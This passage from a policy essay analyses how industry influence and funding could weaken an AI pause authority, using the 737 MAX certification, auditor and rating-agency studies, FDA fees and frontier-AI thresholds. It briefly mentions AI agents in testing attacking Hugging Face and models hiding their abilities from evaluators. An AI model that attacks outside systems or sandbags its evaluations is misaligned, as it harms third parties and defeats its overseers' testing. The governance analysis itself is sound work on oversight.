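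Congress had encouraged delegation as well. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. Ali Bahrami, then an FAA manager, co-led the resulting committee with a Boeing official, and the FAA used its recommendations to expand the ODA programme. Bahrami later worked for the aerospace industry's trade association, then returned in 2017 to run aviation safety at the FAA. In October 2018, 24 days before the first crash, Congress passed another law that favoured fuller delegation. It came too late to affect the 737 MAX's certification, but it shows that the FAA's managers weren't acting against the wishes of elected politicians.

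The most useful evidence for separating these explanations comes from after the crashes, when the FAA knew how MCAS worked and was under worldwide scrutiny. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had still "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The committee had a Republican chairman, so Democratic partisanship can't explain the finding. The FAA said that a number of the committee's allegations were unsubstantiated. If the finding is right, the FAA's ignorance of MCAS can't explain Boeing's influence over the tests.

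Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a pattern, harm to the public and an effort by the industry. By that definition, the case for capture is fairly strong for the FAA's wider relationship with Boeing but weaker for MCAS itself, because officials never made an informed choice in Boeing's favour. The FAA had instead accepted a system in which bad news might not reach it. In February 2017, a month before certification, its employees' unions warned that it contradicted human nature to expect a company under financial pressure always to judge its own compliance correctly. If the FAA had merely lacked staff, it might have postponed the certification, or at least kept the two safety analyses.

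Even so, this was weak capture, since few people would feel safer with no FAA at all. The FAA had also enforced its rules against Boeing before, and in 2015 it settled a series of cases for $12 million. The agreement barred the two people in charge of Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company. This condition was sensible, but the fine was tiny compared with the more than $80 billion in gross profit that Boeing made from 2010 to 2015.

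### A grounding that came late

The FAA's nearest equivalent to ordering a pause is grounding an aircraft, which it had to consider after the first 737 MAX crash. Instead, it issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that told pilots which procedure to follow if the stabiliser moved by itself. Officials deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

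Officials may have believed that the directive would protect passengers for a few months. But it relied on pilots to recognise the fault quickly, an assumption that the first crash had called into question. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the accident. We can't tell from the evidence how much of the FAA's delay was due to capture and how much to misplaced confidence. Foreign regulators could act without the FAA because they controlled their own airspace, but a foreign government couldn't stop an American AI developer's training run in the same way.

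Boeing also had strong reasons to avoid these crashes. The grounding cost it about $20 billion, roughly 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. So a company can take a risk that is terrible for its own shareholders, because the savings are certain and immediate while the disaster seems remote. Developers' fear of causing a catastrophe gives some protection against a blocked pause, but the 737 MAX suggests that an authority shouldn't rely on it.

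### The case for delegation

Air safety improved greatly while the FAA was delegating certification. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in an accident over the whole period. The FAA reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in two decades. Most aviation authorities delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than a government inspector can.

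This record is strong evidence that delegation needn't be disastrous, but it is weaker evidence for the ODA. Most airliners flying in those years had designs the FAA certified before 2009, and their safety also depended on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The 787, which Boeing developed partly under the new system, had two battery incidents in January 2013 that led the FAA to ground it. Two troubled designs are too few to prove that the ODA was worse than the older system, but the designs it covered didn't match the excellent record of the fleet as a whole.

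Years without accidents may also have weakened oversight. The House committee thought they had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent and encouraged them to equate compliance with safety. An AI authority could make the same mistake after several years in which models passed its tests and nothing terrible happened.

### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers inside the agency, and it prohibits managers from interfering with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can move an aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate approval of certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. If that last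 rule had applied in 2016, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the safety analyses.

The law mainly addressed design, and the next failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and hadn't replaced the four bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision, and listed ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. According to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, the inspector general later found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing.

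This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day. It also limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build, which is a closer parallel to a limit on the pace of AI development than anything the agency did in 2019.

| Date | What the FAA did |
| --- | --- |
| November 2019 | Took back the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Took back the same certificate for the 787; renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, not the usual five |
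| January 2024 | Capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | Renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue some final certificates again, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raised the production cap to 42 a month |

The FAA never took back the whole delegation programme, probably because it didn't have the staff to replace 1,500 people. It took back one task at a time and later returned part of that work on trial. The FAA and Boeing alternate weeks, so inspectors can compare their own findings with Boeing's on similar aircraft, which tests a company's honesty better than reading its paperwork. Bank regulators can compare federal and state examiners in much the same way.

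The ban on interference has proved harder to enforce. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still influence representatives' pay and layoff rankings. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative thought the plane didn't meet the standards. The representative refused, which is encouraging, but the pressure was much the same as in 2016. Two weeks later, the FAA announced that it would return some certification powers to Boeing.

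### An FAA for AI

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used the FAA as a model for AI regulation in June 2026. It proposed mandatory tests for models above a threshold of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen those dangers. A public agency or private organisations inspected by the government would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

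Having outsiders test AI models would be stricter on paper than the FAA's practice of letting manufacturers approve most of their own work. But the FAA initially kept 59 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX under its own review, and it ended with 12 of 91. An AI authority with a few dozen evaluators and several new models to assess each month would face the same pressure to hand work back. Embedded evaluators would be less exposed to company pressure than Boeing's representatives, since the developer wouldn't employ them, but embedding them could become a first step towards delegation if the authority came to rely on the developer's staff to run their tests.

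Aviation also has standards that took decades to develop. Engineers broadly agree on what a catastrophic failure is, and a common benchmark allows no more than one per billion flight hours. There is no accepted equivalent for the chance that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon or will escape human control. An AI authority would therefore rely more on judgement than the FAA does, which would give developers more room to argue that a worrying result didn't count. Developers would probably also help write the standards. Even good standards may miss something. The FAA's unfinished review of MCAS in early 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the rules, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex, compliance doesn't necessarily ensure safety.

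AI's lack of accident data is an even larger difference. Two similar crashes within five months were enough to expose MCAS. But if developers released 100 frontier models that each carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance that none caused one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A record of 100 safe releases therefore couldn't confidently rule out a 3% risk per model, which no airline passenger would accept. It would be even weaker evidence about the next model, which would be more capable than the others. An authority that waited for a first AI catastrophe before acting might not get the chance to prevent a second.

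The proposal also focuses on release, much as the FAA focuses on certifying an aircraft before it carries passengers. That timing works in aviation because an uncertified airliner mainly endangers its test crew. But AI agents can harm outsiders before release, as happened when agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967, and the rules let Boeing leave unchanged parts out of the new assessment. Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft, then made it far more powerful after important safety work had finished. An AI developer could likewise call a new model a minor update, or keep training one that had already passed its tests. A pause authority would need to record exactly which version it tested and decide for itself when a change was large enough to require new tests.

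## Does industry funding bend a regulator's judgement?

Passengers and taxpayers fund the FAA, but Boeing paid the 1,500 Boeing employees who did much of the checking for the 737 MAX's certification. An AI authority could avoid that arrangement by hiring enough evaluators of its own, but the easiest source of money for their salaries is the industry it would oversee.

The influence companies gain by funding a regulator depends on the terms of the funding. Companies owe a *compulsory levy* by law, whatever they think of the regulator. A company pays a *user fee* to fund the regulator that reviews it, usually for each product. *Membership dues* fund a body that companies choose to join. Under *issuer-pays*, the party that needs an assessment chooses and pays the assessor, as borrowers do when they hire a credit rating agency.

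| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the reviewer | Can the payer stop paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory levy | The government, or a body it supervises | The law | No |
| User fee | The government, often after talks with industry | The law | Only by not submitting a product |
| Membership dues | The members or their board | Each company, by joining or not | Yes, by leaving |
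| Issuer-pays | The two sides, by contract | The company under review | Yes, by hiring someone else |

The label on a payment can be misleading. For example, FINRA's members pay dues, but these are in practice a levy, because a brokerage firm that deals with the public can't lawfully leave FINRA.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that the terms matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so this was an issuer-pays system. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. Yet auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings.

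*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half the factories at random and, for two years, randomly assigned their auditors. They paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, nearly twice the going rate. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

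Engineers also made unannounced visits to some of those remaining factories, and their readings showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where a factory could pass without its result looking suspiciously clean. Auditors put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

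Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut these false reports by about 80%. In response, factories reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

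Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, better pay, repeat readings and a bonus for accuracy together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from each. The central fund was also research money, not a charge on the factories. A fixed levy would probably produce similar results, since no factory could cut its auditor's pay by complaining, but nobody tested that.

The repeat readings would be the hardest part for an AI authority to copy. Engineers could settle a dispute about smoke by measuring it again, but no instrument can do the same for two teams that disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities. A second test might only add another disputed result.

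### When rating agencies began to charge borrowers

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Around 1970, cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share and so harder to sell, and Moody's began to charge borrowers instead. Its competitor S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P changed.

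When only Moody's charged borrowers for ratings, it gave higher ratings than S&P. S&P began charging borrowers too in 1974, and the difference disappeared because its ratings rose. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved a borrower $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that would bring larger fees or whose borrowers had weaker credit, where it had more reason to please the borrower.

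A higher rating can still be accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and found that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to precede higher profits. Bonsall attributes this to companies telling the agencies they hire things that outsiders don't know, so S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned good news.

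Both accounts could be partly right, since a company has more reason to share good news than bad. For AI, Bonsall's finding supports giving evaluators access more than it supports having developers pay them. A developer might well show more to an evaluator it had hired, but a statute could require the same disclosure without letting the developer choose the evaluator. The older model, in which the users of a rating pay for it, seems even less workable for AI than it was for bonds, because everyone would benefit from knowing that a model was dangerous, including people who hadn't paid for the test.

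### Would competing evaluators be more honest?

A natural remedy for a paid judge who may be biased is to license several and let them compete. Something close to this happened in credit rating when a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates.

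Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings were less informative to investors about bond prices and worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer. When Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

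Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. A rating agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from being wrong, and a new rival reduces those future profits. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict, but companies' accounts predicted defaults as accurately in the industries where Fitch had grown as in others.

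The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This more directly challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings than the result on defaults. Becker and Milbourn also cite research that found competition improved forecasts among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. Competition seems more likely to help when evaluators compete to please the people who rely on them.

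Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verification organisations would compete for the developers' business, so the rating agencies are the closer precedent. A developer could also look for an evaluator whose methods happened to suit its models. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the issuer, and that issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. The pattern was strongest for complicated bonds. Investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher interest on bonds with flattering ratings. The public has no similar protection against a flattering safety certificate, because it bears the risk whether or not it believes the evaluator.

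Moody's and S&P limit this kind of shopping for ordinary American corporate bonds by rating nearly all of them, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do this because public companies publish their accounts. They couldn't do it for the complex mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, because an issuer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Unreleased AI models present the same problem, since an evaluator that the developer hasn't hired usually has nothing to test.

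### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration offers the strongest case for funding a regulator with industry money. In the 1980s it often took more than two years to decide on a new drug, and patients with AIDS were among those demanding faster access. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge manufacturers and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90% of applications for new kinds of drugs within ten months of accepting them, or within six months for priority drugs.

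A manufacturer pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a full drug application. It owes the money whether or not the drug is approved, and it can't take the drug to a more lenient American regulator. The arrangement therefore lacks the two features that did the most damage in Gujarat. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug isn't automatically approved, so the agency can legally keep a company waiting.

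The industry gains influence through the size of the fee programme and the need to renew it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that the FDA negotiates the terms with manufacturers every five years, reports to them on how it spent their fees and whether it met its deadlines, and meets them far more often than it meets the public. The institute cites an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. By the agency's own figures, fees pay for about that share of its regulation of human medicines, but a little under half of its work overall. Reviewers would lose their jobs if Congress let the programme lapse, which gives FDA leaders a strong reason to reach a deal that manufacturers will support.

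#### Approvals just before the deadline

In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, looked for harm from the deadlines. Approvals had bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind.

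Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very imprecise, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to almost 28 times the odds of withdrawal. FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the correct data showed no significant link. In a 2012 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion.

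Other researchers asked whether the programme as a whole had made medicines less safe. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found that it had sped up approvals, and found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. In a 2008 cost-benefit study, Tomas Philipson, Berndt and others estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

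Both sets of results can be true, because a faster system can save many lives overall even if its most hurried decisions are worse than the rest. But neither set separates the effect of the fees from the effect of the deadlines. Congress could have set deadlines for an agency funded by taxes, or charged fees without deadlines. Manufacturers wanted deadlines in exchange for paying the fees, and an AI developer would probably ask for the same thing.

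Under Hassabis's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release. An evaluator who found something alarming on day 28 would have two days to check it and raise the alarm. A shortage of evaluators would block pauses if release could go ahead unless the authority objected in time, and would hold back safe models if release had to wait for approval. The FDA's experience favours requiring approval, with a right to extend the review when a late result needs checking. Patients can die waiting for a late medicine, and delaying some AI models may withhold comparable benefits, but a review that misses a catastrophic danger could lead to the loss of far more than 56,000 years of life.

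### Compulsory payment in finance

FINRA raises more than $1 billion a year, mostly from the brokerage firms it regulates. It proposes its own fees, but the SEC can reject them. More than 3,000 firms pay these fees, and none can leave FINRA and stay in business, so a firm that dislikes an investigation can't respond by withholding its money. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, which could tempt it to punish too much, though its policy is not to tie staff pay to fines.

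Compulsory dues don't determine who runs the organisation. FINRA's rules require governors who represent the public to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues note a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually turns away from the public's priorities. Counting seats won't reveal this drift, because those governors are still classed as public.

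The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, goes further in separating the payer from the regulated firm. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Most of its money comes from a levy on the audited companies, in proportion to their market value, rather than from the audit firms. The SEC approves its budget. A company can't easily refuse to pay, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion to a company whose levy is overdue.

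The levy is only a partial remedy because it funds a second body to oversee auditors whom companies still choose and pay. It also did nothing to stop audit firms from hiring the regulator's staff. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

A levy also does not protect a regulator from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that part and the board survived, but a regulator with a secure income may still have to please the politicians who could abolish it.

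### Who would pay for the Standards Authority?

OpenAI has publicly confirmed the plan for a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but the founders haven't announced who will fund it. They also haven't settled the terms of membership, according to Li's Chinese-language article on the Standards Authority, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead With AI Safety Organisation* (2026). Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would probably not face assessment at first.

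Dues from the three founders, which already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a self-described "industry-supported non-profit", seem the most likely source of funding. The amount would depend on whether the Standards Authority should test models itself, which Li describes as unresolved. Some members of the working group think CAISI doesn't have the resources to do all the testing. A small office could write standards for a few million dollars a year, but a body with its own evaluators would need many times more and would be more exposed if a founder stopped paying.

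Stan reports that the companies have adopted the FINRA model, but this would not protect the Standards Authority, because it would begin without compulsory membership or SEC supervision. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with issuer-pays credit rating, and want money from outside the industry to fund at least the work of defining what counts as safe. The comparison is slightly too harsh for a body funded by pooled dues, because no member hires its own examiner, but the difference is small when the body has three large members.

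Defenders of funding a regulator through membership dues can point to foundations that write technical standards for software. Dataconomy describes one for AI agents, the AAIF, which relies on companies' dues. Its representative Jim Zemlin said that paying doesn't give a company control. That may well be true of a body that publishes file formats, since a member that loses an argument about one has little reason to leave. A member facing a halt has more reason to leave, because it could have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

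### Free use as payment in kind

METR, by contrast, gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors, and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employee donations has become stricter. In an older post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

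But METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers use to measure and bill for the use of their models. Olson reported that critics see free tokens as one of the ties that make safety organisations look too close to the companies, and Barnes herself listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

An evaluator has to run a model to test it, just as a food inspector has to take samples from a factory, so some of this access is not a gift. Charging for it would let developers make scrutiny expensive. But METR also uses the free tokens for its general research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to buy them. It lists about 25 technical staff. If each used $400 worth a day for 250 days a year, the gift would be worth $2.5 million a year. The true figure could be very different, but the tokens would cost the developer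 less than their list price, so they are another valuable favour that a developer can provide cheaply.

Developers could withdraw them at any time, which makes them more like the fees bond issuers pay to rating agencies than like a levy. The law could entitle a pause authority to run any model under review without charge, and the authority could buy whatever else it needed at the ordinary price. This would cost a few million dollars and remove the dependence.

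An evaluator that refuses companies' money can still face other pressures from them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that its evaluators set a fairly high bar for contesting companies' redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to their main assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The evaluators stand by the report's conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but METR's relations with the companies influenced this report, as they later influenced the report on Hugging Face.

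Other evaluators do take payment, including Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Its *Support us* lists model evaluations for Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and work for METR. Epoch AI publishes these contracts so that readers can take them into account. There is no evidence that they changed its results. As with rating agencies in the 1970s, the test would be whether paying clients get better results than others on the same models, but the field is too young and too small for anyone to have measured that.

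### One developer threatens to leave

Suppose an authority has a budget of $100 million and employs 100 evaluators. Three developers pay $30 million each, and smaller companies pay the other $10 million. The authority has evidence that would justify halting one of the three, but the developer disputes the test. The developer's chief executive tells the authority that the company will leave if the halt goes ahead.

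| | Dues a member can withdraw | Fixed levy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget if the developer carries out its threat | $70 million | $100 million |
| Evaluators the authority can no longer afford | 30 | None |
| Extra cost to each of the other two if they fill the gap | $15 million a year | None |
| Budget if all three refuse to pay | $10 million | $100 million, if the law is enforced |

When developers' dues fund the authority, its head has to weigh this halt against the ability to examine every other model. If there is an even chance that the developer would carry out its threat to leave, the authority would lose an average of 15 evaluators by ordering the halt. The loss could easily grow, because the other two developers would have to pay 50% more to keep a regulator that no longer restrained their competitor, and they might leave too. Even an official who cares only about safety could decide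 that acting on a disputed test isn't worth the risk, and ask for another month of experiments instead. No one would have offered a bribe, and the public would never learn that a halt had been considered.

The threat is credible because leaving would free the developer from the halt order as well as the dues. In the earlier example, a 30-day halt cost Anthropic about $550 million. A company in that position would save $580 million in the first year by leaving, only about 5% of it in dues. It would stay only if membership was worth more than this, perhaps because governments or large customers refused to buy from developers without a certificate. For a voluntary body, the freedom to leave is therefore a much bigger weakness than the source of its money. If members paid two years' dues in advance, the 30 evaluators could keep working for a while, but the departing company still wouldn't have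 to stop training.

A levy removes the financial threat, as long as the authority also has legal power over companies that don't want to belong. The developer would owe its $30 million whether it won or lost. It could still go to court or lobby Congress to reduce the levy, but both are slower and easier for outsiders to see than a private call to the head of the authority.

How the law calculates the levy also matters. Suppose the authority charged $5 million for each of 20 model reviews a year. A six-month halt would stop half the reviews and cost it $50 million, giving it a financial reason to avoid ordering one. A tax on training compute would have the same effect. A daily charge to developers for supervising a halt would give the authority a financial reason to keep the halt in place. A fixed annual fee, based on each developer's computing spending the year before, would bring in the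 same amount whatever the authority decided.

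## Who decides the technical thresholds for a pause?

A pause authority with a secure income still needs a rule for when to call a halt. Legislators could write "halt when AI doubles the speed of AI research", but before an official can apply that rule, someone has to choose what to measure, which test to use, where to set the threshold, how much uncertainty to allow and when to revise these choices. Specialists usually settle such questions in technical meetings, long before any model approaches the threshold. A developer that gets its way in those meetings may never need to influence the decision to halt.

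Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes an unusually detailed threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected progress in AI capabilities at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

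Meeting the automated research threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training at a fixed trigger unless it could be certain of safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now commits to pursue goals from its own safety roadmap when it reaches the threshold. An authority could attach an order to pause to the same threshold, so the history of Anthropic's drafting helps show where influence could enter.

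### From an idea to a rule

In February 2026, the policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the improvement in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant capabilities, and described the change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy.

The two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments.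 If these matter equally, the speed-up researchers need is the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, which brings the estimate to around ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but even the low end implies that a rule about researchers' productivity would be triggered much earlier than a rule about capabilities. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the later trigger to delay a halt, and it announced the change publicly. But a developer that did want a delay could gain a substantial one by winning an argument over how the threshold is defined.

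The design of a test affects how capable a model appears. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model may score well below its real ability, though Anthropic believed the risk of a large underestimate was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. The motive was reasonable, but if progress doubles in speed, a six-month interval covers as much progress as a year used to.

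The cut-off is partly arbitrary, since there is no known reason why a doubling would be dangerous but an increase of 1.8 times would be safe. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same point about 10^26 operations, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. No research had found that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and the bill's supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. Laws often use arbitrary lines, but a developer can more easily argue for a higher number when nobody can show that the existing one is right.

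A threshold based on the pace of AI progress depends on how that pace is calculated and what it is compared with. Anthropic defines double the pace as two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is nine times, and two years of progress is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. An official who mistakenly doubled nine to get 18 would order a halt when progress was only about 1.3 times its normal pace. Anthropic's baseline is its fastest sustained progress over at least three generations of models, from before AI contributed much to research. A threshold of twice its average pace would be easier to reach.

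A rule can include a buffer so that tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. If nobody can measure the buffer, a developer can argue that its model is still safely short of the danger point.

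Thresholds also need updating. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Its May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision makes sense because the technology changes quickly, but the need to revise a threshold often becomes obvious only when a model approaches it, which is when the developer has the most to lose.

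Small concessions at each stage can add up. Suppose a company's AI is actually improving at 2.2 times its earlier pace, and the authority must order a halt once the pace reaches 2 times. If the company wins four technical arguments, each lowering the estimate by 5%, the estimate falls to about 1.8 (2.2 × 0.95^4). An official could then apply the rule honestly and still fail to order a warranted pause. Advocates of a halt could push an estimate of 1.8 above the threshold in the same way.

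### Three measures of one company

If an authority had to order a halt once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research, and could choose how to measure that pace, its decision could depend heavily on the measure. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In September, it had published an estimate, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision. METR's estimate of a doubled pace on well-specified tasks provides a third measure.

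| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Pace it would imply | Position against a doubled pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code contributed per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Over 45 times | Far past |
| Share of research and development led by Claude | 26% | About 1.35 times | Short |
| Progress on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier speed | About 2 times | Level |

The figure of 1.35 assumes that Claude does its 26% of the work without help, leaving people to do the other 74%. The same staff could then complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. The estimate is too low if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, and too high if people spend much of their time supervising it. Claude's share had been below 1% in February, so this measure might not have stayed below the threshold for long.

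The amount of code written is a poor measure of research because coding is only part of the job, a problem commenters discussed in response to a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR. If engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and research needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double their research and the code they need for it. A 45-fold increase in code therefore suggests that much of the additional code contributes less to research than the earlier code did. One commenter said that easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

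METR's measure fits the rule best because it tracks improvements in the models themselves, but it also depends on technical choices. For its main analysis, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that counting Anthropic's recent unreleased models had raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

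An authority that settled on the figure of 1.9 would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Brinsa gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of models. Because that range includes 2, the authority couldn't order a halt if it had to show that the pace exceeded 2, but the developer would have to stop if it had to show that the pace was below 2. Each side could defend its preferred rule as statistically sound, because the data don't determine which error is worse.

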